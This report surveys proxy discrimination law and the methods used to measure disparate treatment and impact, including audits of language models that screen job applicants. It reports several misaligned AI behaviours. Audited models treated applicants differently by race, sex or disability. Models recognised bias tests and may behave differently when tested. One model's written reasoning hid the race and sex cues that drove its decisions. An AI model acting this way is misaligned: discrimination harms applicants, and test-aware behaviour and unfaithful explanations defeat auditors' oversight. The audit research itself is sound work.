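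The EU's Court of Justice has been more flexible and less predictable. In 2021 it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs might be, because some religions require a head covering. The second ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test of exact correspondence, because people also wear large signs for political reasons. Yet in 2017 the EU court had refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

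### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Weerts and colleagues derive a two-part test for algorithms from these cases. The first part, *proxy capacity*, requires that a feature or combination of features be inextricably linked to the protected attribute. The second, *proxy use*, requires that the feature significantly influence the decision and that the person be treated less favourably as a result. Unlike Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the test does not require a claimant to show that the model relies on the feature because of its link to the group.

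A strong correlation is probably not enough for capacity. Weerts and colleagues argue that courts have in practice looked for a deterministic link, though no court has said so explicitly. For example, a woman could say she would not be pregnant but for her sex. Where same-sex couples cannot marry, a gay applicant could say he would be married but for his sexual orientation, so a credit model that rewarded marriage would discriminate directly against him.

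An overall measure of correlation can miss a link between a feature and a protected characteristic if the link holds for only some of the feature's values. Weerts and colleagues show this with data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. A feature describing each person's relationship to the householder had an association of only 0.271 with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people with the value "husband" were men. All but three of the 2,331 people with the value "wife" were women, so a model that penalised that value would penalise women almost exclusively.

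The link may also appear only when features are combined. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year but now has female graduates. Attendance alone does not reveal a person's sex, but if an employer requires applicants to have attended the school and to be above a certain age, only men may qualify. It is not yet clear how complicated a combination the courts will accept.

Proxy use is easier to check for a single feature. The claimant changes that feature, runs the model again and sees whether the result improves. Even if it does, the feature must be a reason for the decision and not just part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. The employee argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, but the tribunal found that the manager dismissed her because of the breakup, not her sex.

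### From Rule 2 to a perfect match

In the lending example, Rule 2 approves only northerners. If the lender adopted it to exclude group B, that would be disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in the UK, because group membership would be a reason for the refusals. A model might instead have learned the rule from accurate repayment records, using postcode as its only feature.

The rule refuses 400 people from group B and 100 from group A. Because it also disadvantages members of A, the people it disadvantages do not correspond exactly to group B, and a British court would treat the case as indirect discrimination. In Weerts and colleagues' terms, the model clearly uses the postcode, but the postcode lacks sufficient capacity. In the US, group B would have a disparate impact claim.

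Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the answer depends on why postcode predicts repayment. The table gives repayment rates for two imaginary cities.

| | North, group A | North, group B | South, group A | South, group B | All north | All south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group matters | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 74% |
| Only district matters | 86% | 86% | 74% | 74% | 86% | 74% |

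In the city where only group matters, postcode adds no predictive information once the lender knows an applicant's group, so Rule 2 is proxy discrimination. In the city where only district matters, Rule 2 has an ordinary disparate impact. But a lender without group data would find the same repayment rates, 86% and 74%, in both cities and learn the same rule. A lender who deletes the group column to avoid discrimination therefore loses the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

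Now suppose all 500 members of group A live in the north and all 500 members of group B live in the south. Rule 2 then makes the same decisions as a rule that refuses everyone in group B. It satisfies the British requirement of exact correspondence, and the lender could not defend it as accurate. Weerts and colleagues would also require a plausible causal explanation for the statistical match. Legally enforced segregation would meet this condition, unlike a coincidence in a small sample, because members of B could say that they would live in the north but for their group.

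Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards a person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of treating them adversely. On that account, a lender who knew nothing about the groups would discriminate only indirectly, even if the proxy matched group membership perfectly.

American law does not clearly settle whether relying on a proxy that perfectly matches a protected group is disparate treatment. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews", presuming intent because nobody would have a sensible reason for such a tax. A lender, however, has an obvious reason to want a predictor of repayment, and *Feeney* suggests that such a reason can protect a policy even when almost everyone it favours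 belongs to one group.

Prince and Schwarcz's test also fails when district and group match perfectly. If nobody from A lives in the south and nobody from B lives in the north, the lender cannot compare districts within a group. Tschantz notes that when two features predict an outcome equally well, an auditor needs knowledge from outside the data to decide which is the proxy for the other.

### Fagan's cap on proxy power

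Fagan proposes to regulate proxies by degree. He would have courts estimate a model's *proxy power*, the extent to which race or another protected attribute indirectly explains the outcome. A court could treat the knowing use of a perfect or near-perfect substitute as disparate treatment when less closely related features would work. Among other equally accurate models, a firm would have to use the one with the least proxy power. Because estimates of proxy power are imprecise, he also suggests a cap, below which courts would ignore differences between models.

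One of Fagan's measures uses R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of features explains. An analyst calculates R-squared for the model's features, adds race and calculates it again. The increase is the model's proxy power. As an example, he caps proxy power at 5 percentage points. If adding race raises R-squared by 4 points for one admissions model and by 6 for another, the college should prefer the first. If both increases are below 5, the college can stop searching for a better model. He expects the right limit to differ between industries and to change with experience.

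This measure is seriously flawed because it gives a perfect proxy a score of zero. In the city where only group matters, postcode explains 2.25% of the variation in repayment, and postcode and group together explain 6.25%, so the model's proxy power is 4 points. If postcode matched group perfectly, it would explain the full 6.25% by itself. Adding group would then contribute nothing, and the measured proxy power would be zero, the same as in the city where only district matters.

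The same thing happens in Fagan's own example of a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. These two variables together explain all the variation in default, but only because they reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status cannot raise an R-squared of 100%, so the model's measured proxy power is zero even though it consists entirely of proxies.

Fagan warns that R-squared can mislead, and mentions another measure that multiplies a feature's correlation with the group by its importance in predicting the outcome. That would catch a perfect proxy. But it would give postcode the same score in both imaginary cities, because postcode has the same correlation with the group and the same predictive power in each. A workable cap needs a measure that separates what postcode predicts on its own from what it predicts through its correlation with the group.

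### Are almost all useful features proxies?

The main objection to any rule against proxies is that it would leave decision-makers with very little information to use. Lenders rely on income, debt and credit scores, all of which correlate with race in the United States. Many training methods also give some weight to every feature associated with the outcome. Tschantz concludes that a strict ban would either need an artificially narrow definition of proxy discrimination or "disallow almost all classification".

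One reply is that correlation alone is not enough. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, using income would not be proxy discrimination if income predicted repayment equally well within each group. But many features probably predict an outcome partly directly and partly through their link to group membership, and the definition covers any feature whose usefulness comes "at least in part" from that link. The British requirement of exact correspondence avoids the objection more completely, since income is not an exact proxy for any race. However, it excludes even very strong proxies. The group of drivers that was 90% dark-skinned would not meet it, so a claimant would have to show that skin colour was a reason for the decision.

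According to Tschantz, Grimmelmann and Westreich would require an employer whose model has a disparate impact to explain why its features predict job performance, other than by standing in for race. If the employer could not, they would have a court assume that the model effectively uses race. This would bring some unwitting proxy use close to disparate treatment. The requirement would also be hard to meet for a model with hundreds of features, many of which its own developers may be unable to explain.

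Fagan replies that courts can compare models and remove a proxy when doing so does not reduce accuracy, so they need not ban correlated features. In his example, an employer hires 100 people using a model that includes their undergraduate major, which correlates with sex. The model selects 60 men and 40 women. Without the major, it selects 50 of each, and the projected profit is $20 million either way, so the employer should drop the feature. This comparison resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative in an ordinary disparate impact claim, and it works even if people disagree about whether the major is a proxy.

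It helps less when the protected attribute does predict the outcome. In the city where only group matters, dropping postcode would make the lender's predictions worse, so the lender could keep using it unless someone found a better substitute. Finding one would mean learning why members of group B repay less often, perhaps because they have less secure jobs, and measuring that cause directly.

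## How is disparate treatment measured?

If a tester can run a model, the simplest way to measure disparate treatment is to change an applicant's protected attribute, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. This attribute-flip test works on any model that has a field for race or sex. Language models that screen résumés usually have no such field, so testers instead change something that signals the group, most often the applicant's name.

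Both methods measure whether the attribute affects the decision, but they cannot show why someone adopted the model. A claimant who suspects deliberate use of a proxy therefore also needs documents or other evidence of purpose.

### The attribute-flip test

Write the model as f(x, z), where z is the protected attribute and x is everything else the model takes as input. The tester collects a large number of applicants, calculates f(x, A) and f(x, B) for each of them, and reports two figures:

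- flip rate = the share of applicants for whom f(x, A) ≠ f(x, B)
- average difference = the mean of f(x, A) − f(x, B)

The flip rate measures how often the decision changes, and the average difference measures how far it changes and in which direction. For a yes-or-no decision, the tester counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

Rule 1 in the lending example requires a credit score of 600 from group A and 650 from group B. Suppose the 1,000 applicants have these scores:

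| Credit score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision if in A | Decision if in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 200 | 130 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 600 to 649 | 80 | 70 | Approve | Refuse |
| 650 or above | 220 | 300 | Approve | Approve |

The 150 applicants in the middle row would get a loan as members of A but not as members of B. The flip rate is therefore 15%, and the average difference is 15 percentage points because every change favours A. Rule 1 approves 300 of the 500 applicants in each group, so a tester who compared only approval rates would find no difference between the groups.

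Rule 2 depends only on where an applicant lives, so changing the applicant's group never changes the decision. Both figures are zero, even though the rule approves 80% of A and 20% of B.

The flip rate and the average difference can also differ. A hiring model might favour men among younger applicants and women among older ones. If, out of 1,000 applicants, it would hire 50 only if they were listed as men and another 50 only if they were listed as women, the flip rate is 10% and the average difference is zero.

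The guide from the Stanford AI Lab relates this kind of test to the comparisons between similar employees that claimants use in court, except that the tester constructs the similar person. In one of the guide's examples, software for detecting abusive comments scored the same sentence differently depending on whether the writer claimed to be gay or straight.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Any model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input passes automatically, because the tester has nothing to change. For such a model, passing shows only treatment parity. Rule 2 would pass even if district matched group perfectly, or the lender had chosen the rule to exclude group B.

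A model that has the group field can pass for a similar reason. If district predicts group almost perfectly, training may give all the weight to district and none to group.

Flipping an attribute can also produce a profile that matches few or no real people. In the census data that Weerts and colleagues analysed, for example, virtually every "husband" was a man. If a tester changes one of these men to a woman but leaves "husband" in place, the training data contains almost no similar cases, so the model's output is little evidence of how it treats real women. The tester could also change "husband" to "wife", but would then have to decide which other features to change. If a woman who took three years off work to raise children is changed to a man, for instance, the tester has to decide whether to keep the career break.

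The Stanford guide lists deeper objections. A person's race and sex are fixed at conception, so nearly everything on an application comes afterwards and may partly result from them. Holding those features constant hides that part of the effect. Some scholars doubt that it makes sense to ask what the same person would have been like with a different race. These objections matter more for a claim about what would have happened to a real applicant of another race than for a test of whether a model responds to a particular field, which only requires changing that input.

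One response is to test with more realistic applicants. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience and home state vary with race and sex roughly as they do among real workers. Because the groups differ in many ways at once, a tester needs causal methods to separate the effects of these differences.

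### Paired testing of employers and landlords

People tested for discrimination this way long before they tested models. Fair-housing organisations sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with matching incomes and stories, to ask the same landlord about the same apartment. Economists later ran similar tests on employers by post.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise the two best-known experiments with employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points across about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

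Résumé experiments rely on random assignment and large numbers because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names. The same approach works for software that outsiders cannot inspect. The Stanford guide describes an experiment in which researchers opened 1,000 fresh browser sessions and randomly set the gender in Google's ad settings to male or female. All the sessions then visited the same job websites. Google showed an ad about changing careers 1,816 times to the male group and 311 times to the female group.

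The test is much easier to run on a language model, because a researcher can submit the same résumé under both names thousands of times. A name-swap audit is therefore an attribute-flip test that changes a name instead of a field for race or sex. The audit is more complicated, though, because a name carries more information than a field does, and many language models give different answers when the same prompt is repeated.

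### Recent audits of language models in hiring

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read a real job posting and a fictitious candidate profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. For race, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It favoured the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443. The average difference was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

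Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. A preference for Black or female applicants is also disparate treatment, because Title VII protects people of every race and sex.

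Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human instructions and norms. They tested only one model from before 2024, so their results can't show how typical the old pattern was. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested this explanation more directly by comparing ten models before and after alignment. In all, they had 29 models make 70,800 choices each between two résumés, across 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright.

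The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In a choice between an equally qualified man and woman, a 13% advantage means that the woman is chosen only about 53 times in 100.

Alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates by roughly 400%, but it also increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Before alignment, the models had barely responded to gender, race or qualifications, so much of the change came from models starting to respond to the résumé at all.

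Two later audits found no significant effects in recent general-purpose models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose names signalled different races. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Shortlisting rates for Black and white job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

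*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 résumés from 11 occupations. Neither names nor stated attributes had a significant effect on either model's scores or rankings.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. If one of Vohra and Ravikiran's five models had a bias of that size and the other four had none, the average would be only about 0.2 points, too small for their test to detect. When their models rated job applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones. The difference was not significant after the correction, but it is in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' results.

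Results may also depend on the form of the question. Wang and colleagues required a choice between two candidates, so even a slight preference could decide between close rivals. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When they asked the models to rank four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models tied them every time. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models treat race specially.

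A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the four applications had been identical, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications varied in quality, so that the names stood out less, that fell to 2%. The version with varied applications showed no significant racial gap in hiring either, which is better evidence than the ties. However, the first candidate on the list gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any for race. An audit that always listed the white name first could mistake this for racial bias.

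Random variation in a model's output can hide a bias or look like one. Ul Haq and colleagues ran each model seven times on unchanged résumés and compared each run's top five candidates with the top five by average score. A typical run of GPT-6 Luna left out 30% of the reference candidates, and a typical run of GPT-6.1 Sol left out 18%. Adding a name or a stated attribute removed between 25% and 50% of Luna's original top candidates, depending on the group, and between 4% and 15% of Sol's. Someone who ran Luna only once with each name might have attributed random changes to the names.

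The same audit included JEV, a more specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text and gives nearly the same answer each time. JEV showed several statistically significant effects, but the largest was only 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. The same trivial bias can therefore be statistically significant in a stable model but not in an erratic one.

To allow for random variation, a tester should compare the gap between groups with the difference between repeated runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found an error in their first attempt at this. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs, and the gap was about 2.4 times as large. But the range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing a range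 of six with a range of two. After correcting this, they still found small but consistent differences in four hiring tests. White men's names received the lowest scores in all four, and the highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

### Prompt wording and realistic context

Most audits use short, artificial prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examines the effect of prompts that more closely resemble a real employer's. The study began with résumés, a short instruction to screen candidates, and one of four warnings against bias. With these prompts, the racial gap was close to zero, as in earlier studies.

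They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same warnings. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps for sex were usually smaller and favoured women.

The results were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it barely changed the gap.

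An employer therefore can't rely on an audit that used a different prompt. All of these models now have successors, which may not react in the same way. Ul Haq and colleagues gave the GPT-6 models full job descriptions and found no significant bias, but they also made every model score seven fixed criteria, which may have left less room for irrelevant information to affect the result.

Tests of how wording affects ratings can also mislead if the Black and white names are attached to different applications. This happened in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's samples, where rephrasing the instructions appeared to shift ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

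### What else a name signals

A name that suggests race may also suggest class, age or national origin. For example, because first names go in and out of fashion, Yu and colleagues chose names for their résumés according to age as well as sex.

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also judged the Black names to be of lower social status in 56% of ratings, compared with 0% for the white names, and judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. If a model scores "Lakisha Washington" below "Emily Walsh", the cause may be race, perceived class or both. The distinction matters legally because Title VII covers race but not class.

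*Monocultural Biases* (2026) uses lists that yield around 500 full names for each group, so no single unusual name can determine the result. But if most of the Black names suggest lower status, adding more will not remove the effect of status. It is better to have people rate the names first, then compare only names with similar perceived status and origin. A tester can also swap names within a group. If two white names of different status produce as large a gap as a white name and a Black one, status could explain the result.

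Stating race or sex directly avoids these associations, but real applicants rarely describe themselves that way, and the model may respond differently to a label than to a name. Ul Haq and colleagues found that JEV gave candidates with Asian names slightly lower scores than those with white names, but stating that a candidate was Asian made almost no difference.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several ways of signalling race in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They measured how each signal changed a model's answers across many questions. When the prompts signalled both races in the same way, such as by name, the changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. When they signalled the same race in different ways, the correlation was 0.66.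 The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested a bias in favour of Black users and others a bias against them. Wang and colleagues stated race outright while Gao and colleagues used names, so their results may differ even for the same model.

A name-swap audit can also miss bias triggered by other parts of the résumé, because it changes only the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". The tool would have penalised a résumé that mentioned a women's chess club whether the name on it was a man's or a woman's, so swapping the names would not have revealed the bias. Removing names does not fully solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias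 in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed.

### Evidence from documents

Design documents that list a model's inputs can show, without any test, whether it receives the protected attribute. The Stanford guide reports that after several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to stop its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's customers from considering gender, age or zip code in ads for housing, jobs and credit. But the guide warns that the separate model deciding who sees each ad might still use gender. A claimant therefore needs the list of inputs for every model that affects the decision.

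If the model is simple enough, its structure also shows how it uses each input. Weerts and colleagues note that the size of a feature's coefficient in a linear model indicates how strongly the model relies on that feature.

Documents matter most when the dispute is about purpose. Emails or meeting notes might show that the lender adopted Rule 2 to avoid customers from group B. Inconsistent explanations from the lender would also help group B's lawyers argue that its stated reason for the rule was a pretext.

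The Stanford guide suggests that a company might provide direct evidence of motive merely by building a hiring tool on a language model it knows contains stereotypes. That is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, under which knowledge alone does not prove intent.

A language model's written explanations are much less useful. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. On 63 résumés, changing the signalled race or sex changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned either one.

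### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal calculations can look for reliance on race more directly. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, or vector. Karvonen and Marks averaged these vectors for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race within the model. They then changed every vector v as the model ran:

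v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of the vector along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the average position is 1 for one group and 3 for the other, the edit moves every vector to position 2. The model still processes the rest of the résumé, but it can no longer distinguish the groups along that direction.

Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. After the edit, the gaps in all four open models were below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. This is evidence that the models had relied on something close to race or sex, since removing it eliminated most of the gaps.

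The same method can help identify a proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the race direction came from texts unrelated to colleges. The models therefore probably treated the college partly as a sign of race, not just of prestige or location. But the direction may also include some of what people associate with race, such as class, so the edit doesn't fully solve the problem with names.

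Internal differences can also exist when a model's decisions do not differ. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, identified the internal representation of a user's apparent competence in several open models. Race, gender and social status shifted this representation even when the models' answers showed no disparity. When the researchers altered it directly, the models' hiring decisions changed. A shift that changes no decisions gives an applicant little basis for a legal claim, but it is a sign to developers that another prompt might produce biased decisions.

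Outsiders can do this kind of work only on models whose weights are public. For a closed model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, a claimant would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

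## How is disparate impact measured?

The usual way to measure disparate impact is to compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Under Rule 2 of the lending example, the approval rates are 80% in group A and 20% in group B. Most disagreements are about whom to compare and which differences between people to adjust for. Adjusting for the wrong differences can make even Rule 2's disparity disappear.

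A claimant needs a measure of disparate impact at two steps. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the first step of an impact claim against an automated system usually rests on a statistical disparity in outcomes. The third step also requires a measure, because nobody can show that another model is "less discriminatory" without specifying one. No single metric is legally decisive.

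### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The *difference in selection rates* is one group's rate minus the other's. To get the *impact ratio*, divide a group's rate by the rate of the most favoured group. For group B under Rule 2:

- difference = 20% − 80% = −60 percentage points
- impact ratio = 20% / 80% = 0.25

The table adds Rule 1, which set a higher credit-score threshold for B, and the biased decisions of the lender's staff.

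| | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1.00 |
| Staff decisions | 60% | 30% | −30 points | 0.50 |
| Rule 2 | 80% | 20% | −60 points | 0.25 |

The ratio of selection rates and the difference between them can rank employers differently. If one employer hires 2% of men and 1% of women, and another hires 90% of men and 72% of women, the first has the lower ratio (0.5 against 0.8) but the second has the larger difference (18 percentage points against 1). The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 95% of applicants from group A and 90% from group B has an impact ratio of 0.95 for approvals, but it refuses applicants from group B twice as often.

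In 1978, federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines that contain the *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Rule 2's ratio of 0.25 is far below this threshold. The proposed withdrawal of the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

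The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller disparity can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of one group from applying. A larger disparity may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

Computer scientists often leave these exceptions out. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) turned the rule into a formula in which a data set "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) complain that this formula then spread through popular fairness software under the name of the whole legal doctrine. The ratio alone does not determine liability, whether it is above or below 0.8.

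The formula also differs from the rule it came from in which groups it compares. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 80% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Under the guidelines, the ratio for Black applicants is 30/80, or 0.38. Against the white majority, it is 30/60, or 0.50. If the analyst merges equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants into one "non-white" group, the ratio becomes 55/60, or 0.92, which passes.

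Measures of this kind describe groups, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot explain a single decision. For example, Rule 2's ratio of 0.25 doesn't show why the lender refused a particular southerner from group B.

### Statistical significance

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people it covers. A significance test asks how often a gap at least as large would arise by chance if both groups had the same underlying probability of success. One common test calculates

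z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, p is the rate for everyone together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

| | Hired, group A | Hired, group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
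| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its hiring rates would have been equal if it had hired one more person from group B and one fewer from group A. The large employer passes, even though a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For Rule 2, z is about 19.

A statistically significant difference can be very small. With a million applicants in each group and hiring rates near 50%, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is significant, so software that screens applicants on that scale will almost always show some significant difference. This is why the guidelines count a small disparity only if it also matters in practice.

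Statistical tests can also disagree. If a firm hires 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a chi-square test (whose statistic here is the square of z) gives a probability of about 4.6% that chance would produce a gap this large. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of distributing the same 50 jobs, gives about 7%. Only the first result is significant at the usual 5% level. Watkins and colleagues note that courts consider both tests reliable and choose between them based on the facts of the case.

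Watkins and colleagues write that courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, which they describe as a tool for regulators with limited resources. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, write that courts often apply the rule in employment cases. Employers are safest calculating both the four-fifths ratio and a significance test.

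### Whom to compare

A selection rate needs a denominator, and the law does not always make clear which people to count in it. Watkins and colleagues give the example of a city hiring firefighters to serve Brooklyn. To test for an impact on women, an analyst could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population.

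Applicants may be an unrepresentative group for comparing approval rates, even though they are the obvious choice. If members of group B expect the lender to refuse them, many will never apply, and the approval rate won't reflect the effect on them. Grossman and colleagues think it is better in principle to use everyone who would have qualified for a loan, though often nobody can count these people.

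Recruitment can distort the rate in the other direction. Suppose 100 women apply to a company and it hires 50. After a recruiting campaign, 200 apply and it hires 60. The selection rate for women falls from 50% to 30% even though the company hires more women. The federal guidelines make an exception for this situation.

In policing, search rates can be calculated among people stopped or among all residents, because officers first stop people and then decide whether to search them. Grossman and colleagues studied about 1.5 million stops by 50 California agencies in 2022. Officers chose to search 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. These rates don't account for the possibility that officers stop Black residents on weaker evidence, so the researchers also calculated searches per resident.

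### What to control for

A raw comparison can overstate an unjustified disparity. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income would cover the repayments, and 350 of the 500 applicants in A and 250 of the 500 in B qualify. The impact ratio is 0.71, but applicants with enough income are approved at the same rate in both groups. If income is a legitimate requirement, a comparison that ignores it has *omitted-variable bias*.

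The usual remedy is to control for other features by comparing people who are alike in them. But controlling for the wrong feature hides the disparity, an error called *included-variable bias*. Under Rule 2, an analyst who controls for district will find that the lender approved 100% of northerners and 0% of southerners in both groups, so the 60-point gap disappears. Similarly, an analyst of *Griggs* who compared only workers with the same diplomas and test results would have hidden the effect of the requirements in dispute.

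The right controls therefore depend on the kind of discrimination being measured. A test for disparate treatment controls for everything else the decision-maker considered, to see whether group membership still affects the decision. For Rule 2, the measured effect is correctly zero, because the lender treated people from the same district alike. A test for disparate impact controls only for what is legitimately relevant to the decision.

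Grossman and colleagues warn that researchers often control for too much even when they test for disparate treatment. Controlling for a feature assumes that its use has no racial motive. If the lender used district in order to exclude B, controlling for district would hide deliberate discrimination.

### Adjusting for risk

It is often hard to classify a feature as relevant or irrelevant. For example, a person's district might only weakly predict repayment but strongly predict race. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018) avoids this choice by combining all the features into one estimate of what the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The method has three steps.

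1. **Estimate risk.** Use all the recorded features to predict the relevant outcome, such as default on a loan. The training cases are those in which the outcome is known.
2. **Compare people of equal risk.** Measure the gap in decisions between groups, controlling for estimated risk and nothing else. A feature such as district now counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.
3. **Test for missing information.** Calculate how far the result would change if the decision-maker had seen something relevant that the data do not record.

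Jung and colleagues applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. An officer who believes a person has a weapon may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing, so the relevant risk is the probability of finding a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

The study expressed the gaps as odds ratios. A 57% chance for Black pedestrians is odds of 57 to 43, or 1.33, and a 44% chance for white pedestrians is odds of 0.79, so the odds for Black pedestrians were about 1.7 times as high.

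| Controls | Black pedestrians, odds relative to white | Hispanic pedestrians, odds relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded features | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Risk only | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for everything made the disparity look small because some of the controls, such as "furtive movements", correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. Controlling for risk alone made the disparity larger than the raw figure. By the study's estimates, 2.7% of the white pedestrians had weapons, versus 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so an officer who responded only to risk would have frisked white people more often.

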